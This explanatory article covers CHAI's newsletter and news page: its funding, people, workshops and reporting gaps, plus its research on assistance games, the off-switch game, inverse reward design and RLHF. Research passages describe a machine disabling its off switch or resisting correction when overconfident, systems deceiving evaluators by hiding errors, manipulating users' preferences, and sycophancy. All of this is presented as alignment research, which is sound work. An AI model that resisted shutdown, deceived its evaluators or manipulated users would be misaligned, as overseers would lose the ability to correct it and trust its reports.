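# The CHAI Newsletter and News Page: Research Updates from the Center for Human-Compatible AI

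## What are the CHAI Newsletter and news page, and how often have they appeared?

The CHAI Newsletter is the email bulletin of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, whose members work on keeping artificial intelligence under human control. CHAI has sent it since 2017. The news page on the center's website lists short items about its papers, people and events, going back to the center's launch in August 2016. CHAI also published longer progress reports in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

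### The center and its aim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded CHAI and directs it. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) called the standard textbook for AI students. Most of the starting money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which gave the university $5,555,550 over five years. Alongside Russell, Open Philanthropy (2016) listed seven senior researchers: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. CHAI was therefore a network from the start, and its news has always come from several universities.

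Open Philanthropy cared about the field at least as much as about any particular result. It expected a center at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and to give the subject a firmer place in mainstream machine learning. It estimated a 50% chance that, two years on, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Russell thought the center could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later, so a grant averaging $1.1 million a year left much still to raise. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021. The renewal was $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

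By the spring of 2022, the network had grown to 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5 (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). Affiliates are researchers or writers whose main post is usually elsewhere. The eight who joined between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 included the machine learning researcher Jakob Foerster at Oxford, the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny and the author Brian Christian. The news page includes affiliates' work alongside that of CHAI's own students, which is one reason it covers such a wide range of topics.

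CHAI's stated aim is to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems. Russell's complaint is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective, assume that the objective is complete and correct, and build the machine to achieve it. In the model that CHAI proposes instead, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what that future is, and it treats human behavior as evidence about it. Such a machine has a reason to be cautious and to let people switch it off, since a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine has misjudged what the person wants. (CHAI's best-known formal version of the idea is the assistance game, a mathematical model of a person and a machine who share a goal that only the person knows.)

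"Provably" here means that a mathematical argument shows a machine will benefit people if certain assumptions about the machine and the people hold. Russell says such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions". Such a proof is more of an aim than an achievement. Russell wrote in 2022 that the center was only in the first phase of making the new model practical. A year later Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, wanted proofs that a system will work across expected and unexpected situations. The same passage acknowledged that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, work according to unknown principles, which leaves very little to base a proof on.

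### Reward functions and human feedback

Two technical ideas recur in CHAI's news items, mostly without explanation. The first is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does. Using only these numbers, training adjusts the system to get the highest total it can over a whole run of actions. If a social media company rewards its recommendation system for clicks, the system will get better at producing clicks, and anything else users care about will matter only to the extent that it changes what they click on. Russell blames fixed objectives like this, especially maximizing "engagement", for pushing people toward extremes.

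For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a question about a lease, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgments. Developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score that predicts those choices, and then they train the original system to produce outputs that score highly. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

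The system ends up maximizing a prediction of human approval, which can differ from what is good for people, because people make mistakes and like flattery. One example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In announcing a paper on sycophancy on its news page, CHAI describes a method for reducing unwanted behaviors that RLHF does not discourage enough.

### Newsletter, news page, progress reports

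CHAI keeps up three channels of publicity partly because it wants other AI researchers to give up the standard model, and for that they have to hear about the alternative. In the 2022 report, Russell explains the center's books, talks and interviews by the belief that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". Money is probably another reason, since the center is funded mainly by gifts and donors like to know what their gifts have paid for.

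CHAI emails the newsletter to people who join its mailing list. It describes the newsletter's purpose broadly, as sharing "developments relevant to the Center, its mission, and its people".

Anyone can read the news page. An item is usually a headline and a sentence or two, with a link to a fuller account elsewhere. The launch item, CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is one line linking to an article in Berkeley News, the university's news service. The item on the first grant, CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), gives the sum, the term and Russell's name, and links to the funder's website. In 2018 CHAI often announced a paper with a line of introduction followed by the paper's abstract; by 2023 a short summary had mostly replaced the abstract. Not every item is about the center's own activities. On 1 June 2018,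 for example, CHAI posted a link to an article on the rise of AI by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

CHAI's progress reports are separate from the newsletter and news page. The April 2022 report runs to 17 pages and lists publications, talks, honors, hires and workshops from July 2020 to December 2021. Its links for two events in late 2020 lead to items on the news page, so its compiler evidently drew partly on that page. The report of 31 May 2023 covers the following year in much the same way and adds a long list of Russell's meetings with policymakers. The reports have no fixed schedule, and neither one's count of outputs includes January to April 2022. As of 1 December 2026, the 2023 report was the only one listed under "Annual Reports" in the menu of CHAI's website.

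### A different newsletter with a similar name

The Alignment Newsletter is separate from CHAI's own newsletter, though the two are easily confused. Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, while a PhD student at CHAI, to summarize new research from across the field of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

The mix-up is understandable. Shah first wrote the summaries as weekly emails for people at CHAI and opened them to the public on 9 April 2018, the date of the announcement listed in LessWrong's *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)*. Two weeks later CHAI announced the newsletter on its news page under a headline beginning "CHAI's Rohin Shah Creates New Newsletter". CHAI posted more items in 2019, including one that pointed readers to Shah's review of the newsletter's first year and another reporting that a handful of volunteers had become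 a team of paid summarizers. Issa Rice, who compiled Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, could not tell from Shah's announcement whether the public version was an official CHAI product.

The two newsletters have little content in common, though. CHAI's is about CHAI, while the Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of other people's research that included opinions on it. Shah kept running it after he left for the AI company DeepMind, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. In the audio edition, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, Shah devoted number 173, from July 2022, to DeepMind's recent language models. CHAI published its own newsletter less often, putting out five over the eighteen months to the end of 2021.

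### How often they appeared

That figure of five is the only separate evidence of how often the newsletter appeared, and it is not very independent because it comes from Russell's 2022 report. The main evidence is CHAI's statement that newsletters date from 2017 and have been "a consistent quarterly publication" since 2021, which suggests that the earlier ones came out irregularly. Back issues would settle the question, but a stored copy of the page meant to list them is blank below its introductory line. Web searches turn up no readable issue either, so the claim of a quarterly schedule rests on CHAI's own account.

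The count of five is consistent with that account. CHAI would have produced five issues if it sent one in the second half of 2020 and four in 2021, when the regular schedule began. An unbroken quarterly run from July 2020 to December 2021 would have produced six. This is weak support, because other arrangements would also add up to five. For the following year, Russell's summary of outputs in the 2023 report gives numbers for student papers and completed PhDs but not for newsletters.

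Older copies of the news page have dates, so the frequency of its items can be measured directly. The table shows the average gap between items for three runs of consecutive items.

| Dates of first and last item | Items | Days between them | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March – 13 July 2018 | 10 | 127 | 14 days |
| 26 September – 4 December 2023 | 10 | 69 | 8 days |
| 14 December 2024 – 7 March 2025 | 6 | 83 | 17 days |

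The autumn of 2023 looks like the exception. Within eight days at the end of October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, CHAI posted one item on the summit, one on a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists timed to precede it, and one on a paper about managing AI risks. Without those three items, the pace would have been closer to the other two.

The later, undated list gives a rough check. The twenty-second item from the top advertises a CHAI policy internship with an application deadline of 17 April 2024. If CHAI posted the advertisement before the deadline, those twenty-two items took more than ten months to accumulate, or about two a month at most. While the page was active, it seems to have added an item about every two weeks.

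These are posting dates, which can be weeks later than the events. CHAI's item on the Alignment Newsletter came two weeks after Shah's announcement. The British reissue of Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out on 28 September 2023, and CHAI reported it on 15 November, nearly seven weeks later. So a cluster of posts may mean only that someone at the center had caught up on a backlog.

The newest item, on a paper called *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, dates from 7 March 2025. It was still at the top of CHAI's news page in a copy stored on 1 December 2026, almost 21 months later. Even at the slowest pace in the table, CHAI would have added nearly forty items in that time. A casual visitor could easily miss the gap, because the current layout leaves out the dates that the older one had.

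CHAI remained active after the halt. It held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026, an invitation-only event for about 250 people, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The emails may also have continued, since staff could send a newsletter to the mailing list every quarter without updating the website. In December 2026 the site still had its Newsletters page and an invitation to join the mailing list. But a sign-up form can stay online after a newsletter ends, and CHAI's statement that it publishes quarterly is undated, so it is unclear whether subscribers received anything after March 2025.

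## What do they report about people, events and awards, and what do they leave out?

This section relies on the news page because no back issues of the newsletter were available. A typical item from mid-2021, headlined "CHAI Graduates Accept Positions at Cornell, Stanford", is a single sentence congratulating Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Vael Gates. Readers have to click through to learn that Gilbert went to Cornell and Gates to Stanford. Most items about people give little more than a name and some good news.

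### What CHAI counts as news

The website shows its news in lists of twelve items, which makes periods easy to compare. In the mid-2021 list, CHAI gave more space to talks and media appearances than to papers. For instance, affiliate Brian Christian was on Ezra Klein's podcast, and Stuart Russell took part in a debate on robotics. The newest list, which ends in March 2025, contains almost nothing but papers. Two other lists, from 2020 and 2023, help to show when the change came.

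| Kind of item | Mid-2020 | Mid-2021 | Mid-2023 | To March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Talks and media | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Events | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People joining, leaving or taking jobs | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Awards | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A few items could go in a different row of the table, such as the launch of a research competition, which is counted as an event. Repeats also inflate the later figures, since the ten publication items in the newest list cover nine works and the nine from 2023 cover seven. Moving those items or removing the repeats would not change the overall pattern much.

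CHAI stopped reporting arrivals and departures. Its four most recent lists, which run from about June 2023 to March 2025, contain forty-eight items, and none announces a hire, a new student or a graduate's job. The closest are a 2024 advertisement for a policy internship and a 2023 item about an intern, Sana Pandey, appearing on CBS News. People were still coming and going. According to the center's staff directory, *Our People*, the PhD students Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins left in 2024 and now work at OpenAI. Perhaps CHAI stopped only because these items take more effort, since announcing a new cohort means collecting everyone's details, while anyone can paste in an abstract.

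### Students, staff and alumni

The news about people was best in 2020 and 2021. On 1 September 2020, CHAI (2020) introduced six new PhD students and briefly described each student's interests. Two days later, CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) covered eight interns whom CHAI members had supervised remotely during the pandemic. The following May, CHAI (2021) welcomed sixteen interns and collaborators, its largest cohort yet, from universities including Cambridge, Oxford and Hong Kong.

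Together, these items show that CHAI recruits some of its PhD students from its former interns. Micah Carroll appears as an intern in 2019 and as a new PhD student in 2020. Erik Jenner was an intern in 2021, and a year later CHAI named him as one of four new PhD students. Stephen Casper, who was a Harvard undergraduate when he interned in 2020, came back to speak at the 2025 workshop. But the items can't show how often interns return, because CHAI did not post follow-ups on those who went on to something else.

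CHAI also reported on graduates' jobs in those years. In 2020 Rohin Shah accepted a post at DeepMind, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. CHAI mentioned Hadfield-Menell again in late 2021, when it congratulated five recent alumni on their new roles, so counting headlines would overstate the number of people who had left.

There is one sign of a possible staff change in 2025 or 2026. CHAI's *8th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2024) lists Martin Fukui as assistant director in June 2024, and the staff directory now lists Sarah Otis in that post. The directory is undated, so Otis may have taken over in late 2024 or at any time since.

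### Donations

In December 2020, CHAI (2020) thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $799,000. The fund had given another $247,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with CHAI. The initiative is a nonprofit that employs some of the people who work at CHAI. The next fundraising item, CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021), reported $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from donors who gave through the website.

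Between those two items, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of more than $11 million, over 560 times the size of that spring's donations. The news page has no item on the grant, and neither the list CHAI posted that winter nor the one it posted in the spring mentions it. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the center a total of more than $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who relied on the news items from that period would have thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund was CHAI's main backer.

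CHAI may have left out the renewal simply because it had announced the first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and a renewal is less newsworthy than a launch. Lack of space can't have been the reason, since CHAI had posted an update to its privacy policy as news in 2018.

### Awards, lectures and testimony

The news page reports more honors for Russell than for anyone else. In 2021 Queen Elizabeth made him an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) "for services to artificial intelligence research". Early the next year CHAI reported that he had joined the first group of fellows in AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Futures. Pieter Abbeel won the ACM Prize in Computing, Joseph Halpern joined the National Academy of Engineering, and Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* won prizes in the United States and China.

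These awards reflect the standing of CHAI's members more than its research program. The computing association honored Abbeel as a pioneer of robot learning. CHAI announced that Russell had won the 2019 Feigenbaum Prize for probabilistic reasoning and its use in detecting nuclear tests, which he had worked on well before founding the center. Christian's prizes are closer to CHAI's own subject, but he won them as a writer describing the field.

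In late 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series. He gave four lectures in different parts of the UK. In the first, "The Biggest Event in Human History", he discussed how AI could transform the world and whether people are right to fear it.

Russell's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 had a more direct bearing on policy. In the written version, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) argued that nobody understands how large language models work inside and that they may be forming goals of their own. He reasoned that a model learns to imitate what people write, and people write for a purpose, such as to persuade a reader or win someone's love. A model that imitates the writing well may acquire those purposes too, and something in a conversation can then trigger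 one of them. His example was the Bing chatbot that spent pages urging a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Though consistent with his account, that conversation is weak evidence that the model had a goal, because it would look much the same if the chatbot had merely been continuing a familiar kind of love scene.

Russell's case for regulation does not depend on that example. He asked for basic safety requirements and for any system that violated them to be removed from the market. He also wanted researchers to have access to social media platforms, because outsiders cannot otherwise run large experiments on whether recommendation algorithms push users toward extremes.

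CHAI put the testimony on its website on 11 September, nearly seven weeks after the hearing. It is the longest and most substantial thing CHAI published about Russell's public work that year, but the list of news items for that summer and autumn doesn't include it.

### The annual workshop

CHAI has held a workshop every year since 2017. CHAI (2020) gives attendance at the first four, and each of the next four has a news item.

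| Year | Format | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | In person | 30 |
| 2018 | In person | 50 |
| 2019 | In person | 90 |
| 2020 | Online | about 150 |
| 2021 | Online | over 150 |
| 2022 | In person | nearly 145 |
| 2023 | In person | nearly 200 |
| 2024 | In person | over 200 |
| 2025 | In person | not found |
| 2026 | In person | about 250 invited |

CHAI had hoped to meet in person again in 2021, but CHAI (2021) reported another meeting on Zoom. CHAI (2022) described the return to meeting in person, at the Asilomar conference grounds on the Californian coast, with keynote talks, beach walks and bonfires. CHAI (2023) repeated the sentence about the beach walks and bonfires word for word. The eighth workshop, in June 2024, had over 60 speakers and panelists, and CHAI (2024) called its attendance the highest to date.

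That claim doesn't quite fit with the previous year's *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), which gave the 2023 attendance as "over 200", while the news item gave it as "nearly 200". The news item is probably right, since CHAI posted it two days after the workshop and would hardly have called "over 200" a record in 2024 if it had already reached that number.

The news items contain little about what people discussed, partly because the workshops are private. In 2020 CHAI chose participants from people recommended by previous attendees, but for 2026 it invited anyone to submit a poster on AI safety and guaranteed a place to the presenter of each accepted poster. Discussion that year was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

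The news page doesn't cover the ninth workshop, because it had stopped by then. The workshop's program is on a separate website, where CHAI listed sessions from Thursday 5 June to Sunday 8 June without giving a year. The year was probably 2025, since the weekdays match and one talk was about o3, a model that OpenAI released that April. The program is far more informative than any of the news items. It includes a session of "spooky demos" for showing policymakers what AI can do, and Toyer came back from OpenAI to talk about making its models harder to attack.

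### Mistakes, late news and bad news

Some of the news page's faults are careless mistakes. A 2019 headline reads "CHAI Paper Published in ICLR Proceedings", but a different conference had accepted the paper. An item dated 11 March 2017 describes the close of a forum held that November. Repeats are common. Two papers from the 2020 list appear again in the list CHAI posted that autumn, and the newest list has two entries for one paper, the later of which contains the same text twice.

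Late posting is more misleading. On 18 January 2025 CHAI posted *RvS* (2025), an item on a paper about training AI systems from recorded data. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues had released the paper, *RvS* (2021), in December 2021 and presented it at a conference in 2022. The item reproduces their abstract, which begins "Recent work has shown", without indicating that the work is three years old. CHAI also used to save up news, and in 2018 it posted round-ups of a year of talks by Halpern and by Anca Dragan.

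CHAI hardly ever reports bad news, though readers can sometimes infer it. In 2019 CHAI announced that Adam Gleave and colleagues had submitted a paper, *Adversarial Policies*, to the NeurIPS conference. It next mentioned the paper months later, when a different conference, ICLR, had accepted it. Authors can't normally publish the same paper at both, so NeurIPS presumably turned it down. CHAI is at least occasionally franker about the limits of its results. In one of the newest items, it admits that the methods described have "substantial weaknesses".

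CHAI's posts also leave out some good news. The 2023 progress report records that Russell won the Research Excellence Award of the International Joint Conference on AI in July 2022, but the items CHAI posted between January and about November of that year don't mention it. CHAI also didn't post about Russell's 2025 award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, his place on *TIME*'s 2025 list of influential people in AI, or the June 2026 workshop. The halt in March 2025 explains most of those later gaps, but not the omissions from 2021 and 2022, when CHAI was posting regularly.

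The page seems to be meant for supporters and colleagues, who don't expect a complete record. The item on the 2020 interns, for example, names their mentors only as "Sam and Scott", which makes sense only to readers who already know the group. Those readers don't need a list of rejected papers, and few research centers would publish one, so the page's cheerfulness is defensible. Leaving out the old paper's date and the $11 million is harder to defend, since supporters would presumably want to know about both.

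The progress reports fill many of the gaps. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) runs to 38 pages and includes a list of publications and an account of what alumni went on to do. It is also more candid. Russell concedes that CHAI's work on machines that let people switch them off "does not fully resolve" the problem. The 2023 report counts 32 papers by student researchers and gives dates for many of Russell's meetings with officials. One meeting, with Senator Richard Blumenthal's staff, took place three months before Blumenthal chaired the hearing at which Russell testified.

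But the reports have some of the same faults. The 2023 report twice lists a paper on beating Go programs among Russell's publications, and its cover is dated 31 May although it describes the June workshop in the past tense. No progress report covers the years after 2023, so the main alternatives for those years are the workshop programs and the staff directory. The directory still describes Tania Lombrozo, a Berkeley psychologist, as about to move to Princeton in July 2018.

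## What do they show of CHAI's work on learning what people want?

Over most of a decade, the papers listed on CHAI's news page return to the problem of how a machine can work out what people want when they can't write it down and the evidence they give about it is unreliable. The page is a better guide to CHAI's papers than to its people, because a reader can open the papers. This is often necessary, as with a 2024 paper about voting, where CHAI's entry names only the conference and two of the twelve authors.

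### Assistance games

Two months before CHAI's launch, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the central idea of this work, now called an assistance game. The researchers wanted to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act, assumes that the person is acting well, and infers the reward function behind the behavior. That method has two flaws when the machine is meant to help. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone making coffee will try to get coffee for itself. And someone who just makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare supplies are.

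An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), giving the probability of each next state after both players act
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the true goal θ
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

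The first state and the goal, θ, are drawn at random from the distribution P₀. Only the human sees θ. On each turn, the human and the robot both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program in either as a separate aim. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed the human was acting this way would learn only that θ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth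 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, a robot that expects teaching can infer that the human values the two kinds almost equally. It will then make 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole situation. The robot needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. This problem is exponentially easier than the general one of two cooperating players with private information, but it is still hard. In 2018 CHAI announced a more efficient algorithm for it.

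### Why uncertainty favors the off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot in an assistance game would leave the switch alone. Their robot has three options. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or presses the switch. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is

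Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. If the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

In an invented example, a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the person errs with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. Because the stakes are equal both ways, this threshold is the same as the robot's own chance of doing harm by acting, so the robot should wait only for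 someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

The paper has a gentler model of human error, in which people rarely go wrong when a lot is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more willing the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain, and less when the human supervises erratically. Sometimes it shouldn't wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* assumed a particular form for the robot's beliefs and for human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed both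 assumptions. In the general case, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. They also found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

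Most designers write a reward function, but they write it with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written function as a clue to the intended one. CHAI announced the paper as joint work with OpenAI, where one author held a position.

Call the written reward w and the intended one w*. Both are lists of weights on features of the world, such as how much grass the robot crosses. Let φ(w) be the average features of the behavior that w produces in the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in that environment:

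P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ(w)),

where β is how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w* | w) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ(w)) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written.

In the experiment, a designer builds a robot for terrain that is 70% dirt and 30% grass and forgets that lava exists. The test maps are 5% lava. The training map had none, so a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior there, and the robot can't rule one out. It then plans for the worst case among the rewards it finds plausible, so it goes around the lava. In simulation, robots using this method went into lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier labeled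 the terrain first, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. More seriously, the method works only if the robot starts out giving some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allowed the true reward to take more forms, but the robot still had to start with a suitable range of candidate rewards.

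### Four papers from 2024 on unreliable evidence

By 2024 CHAI's researchers were applying the same concern to RLHF, where the evidence is people's judgments of a system's outputs. The people judging may not see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the system to look good to the evaluator. They proved that, if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened and not on chance, a system that ends up with the wrong behavior must lead the evaluator to overrate it more than the best behavior would ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real performance to stop the evaluator from underrating it ("overjustification"), or both. In their examples, one software installer learns to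 hide its error messages, and another prints long logs that the user doesn't want.

The natural remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best behavior in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. More data can't fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the system suppressed errors. The algorithm therefore can't learn from feedback how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

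People's wants also change, sometimes because of the machine. In the 2016 definition, θ stays fixed for the whole game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ vary over time and respond to what the system does. Its main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Holding the system to his initial wants protects him here, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

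Carroll and colleagues compared eight such definitions of what the system should aim for. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals permits only behavior that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system could only do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when wishes change. That seems a fair point about ordinary favors, but a recommendation system influences far more people than any friend does.

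Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should handle disagreement between people by borrowing from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, with 4 ranking them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner.

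| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with fewest first places (C) and transfer its votes | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options two at a time; if the majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest | B |

Developers who pool people's ratings have already chosen a rule for combining them, perhaps without knowing it. Some standard forms of RLHF amount to a Borda count, which handles near-identical options badly, and chatbots often produce near-identical answers. Averaging lets people sway the result by exaggerating. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by rating it 0, whereas the median would stay at 6. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank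 each set of answers and combining the rankings by an openly chosen rule before training the reward model. Their position paper reports no experiments and doesn't settle which rule to use.

CHAI had earlier approached this problem through assistance games. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied a robot serving several people who might mislead it to get their own way, and how much having to make bad choices to mislead it would discourage them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the more recent work, including proofs that some alignment methods violate basic standards of fair aggregation under certain conditions.

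The last of the four papers, on sycophancy, is the most practical. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input, to detect sycophantic answers. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. They then multiplied the probe's score S by a penalty weight λ and subtracted the result from the original reward R, giving R − λS.

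To measure sycophancy, they had a language model comment on poems, with the user saying "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing. Starling-LM was more positive than its neutral comment for 70% of poems when the user liked them and for 7% when the user disliked them. An impartial critic would have scored about the same both times. In the main test, on 300 poems, another model wrote up to 32 comments on each and the reward model picked the best. As the number of comments grew, the gap between liked and disliked poems widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalty.

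The evidence is narrower than CHAI's announcement implied. CHAI wrote that the paper "demonstrates a generalizable methodology", but the abstract uses the word "suggest", and sycophancy was the only behavior tested. Some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, so the main test was similar to its training data. With a second reward model, choosing the best comment reduced flattery even without the penalty, although the penalty reduced it further.

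### Misplaced certainty

A serious objection to the off-switch argument is that it holds only while the machine has doubts. If the machine in the illustration becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.8 and waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 9.4, so the machine acts. Even if the person pressed the switch, the machine would still think it 84% likely that the action was good and the press a mistake. If the machine is right, this is the toddler in the car again. But the calculation is the same if the machine is wrong because it misunderstands how people's behavior relates to what they want, and then it is discounting the evidence that could correct it. More observation won't necessarily help, because if the true goal isn't among those the machine considers possible, it may just grow more confident in the best of the wrong ones.

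Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded much of this in the original paper. They proved that a machine certain of the goal will defer only to a perfectly rational person, and warned that an overconfident one "will be difficult to correct". They advised designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, which is sound, but describes what a solution would achieve more than how to get one. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and also pointed out that a machine with some other way of learning about the goal might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

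CHAI's later papers partly address this. *Inverse Reward Design* keeps the machine uncertain about situations that its designer never considered. In 2020 CHAI announced a paper on what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in a model of what evaluators believe cause only small errors in the inferred reward, if the feedback is enough to identify the reward. None of these results rules out large errors, which are the main worry, so Russell's 2020 concession about the off-switch work still stands.

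### Assistance games at scale

For years, a more basic complaint was that nobody could solve a large assistance game. Most earlier studies used games with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The paper came out in April 2025, just too late to appear on the news page.

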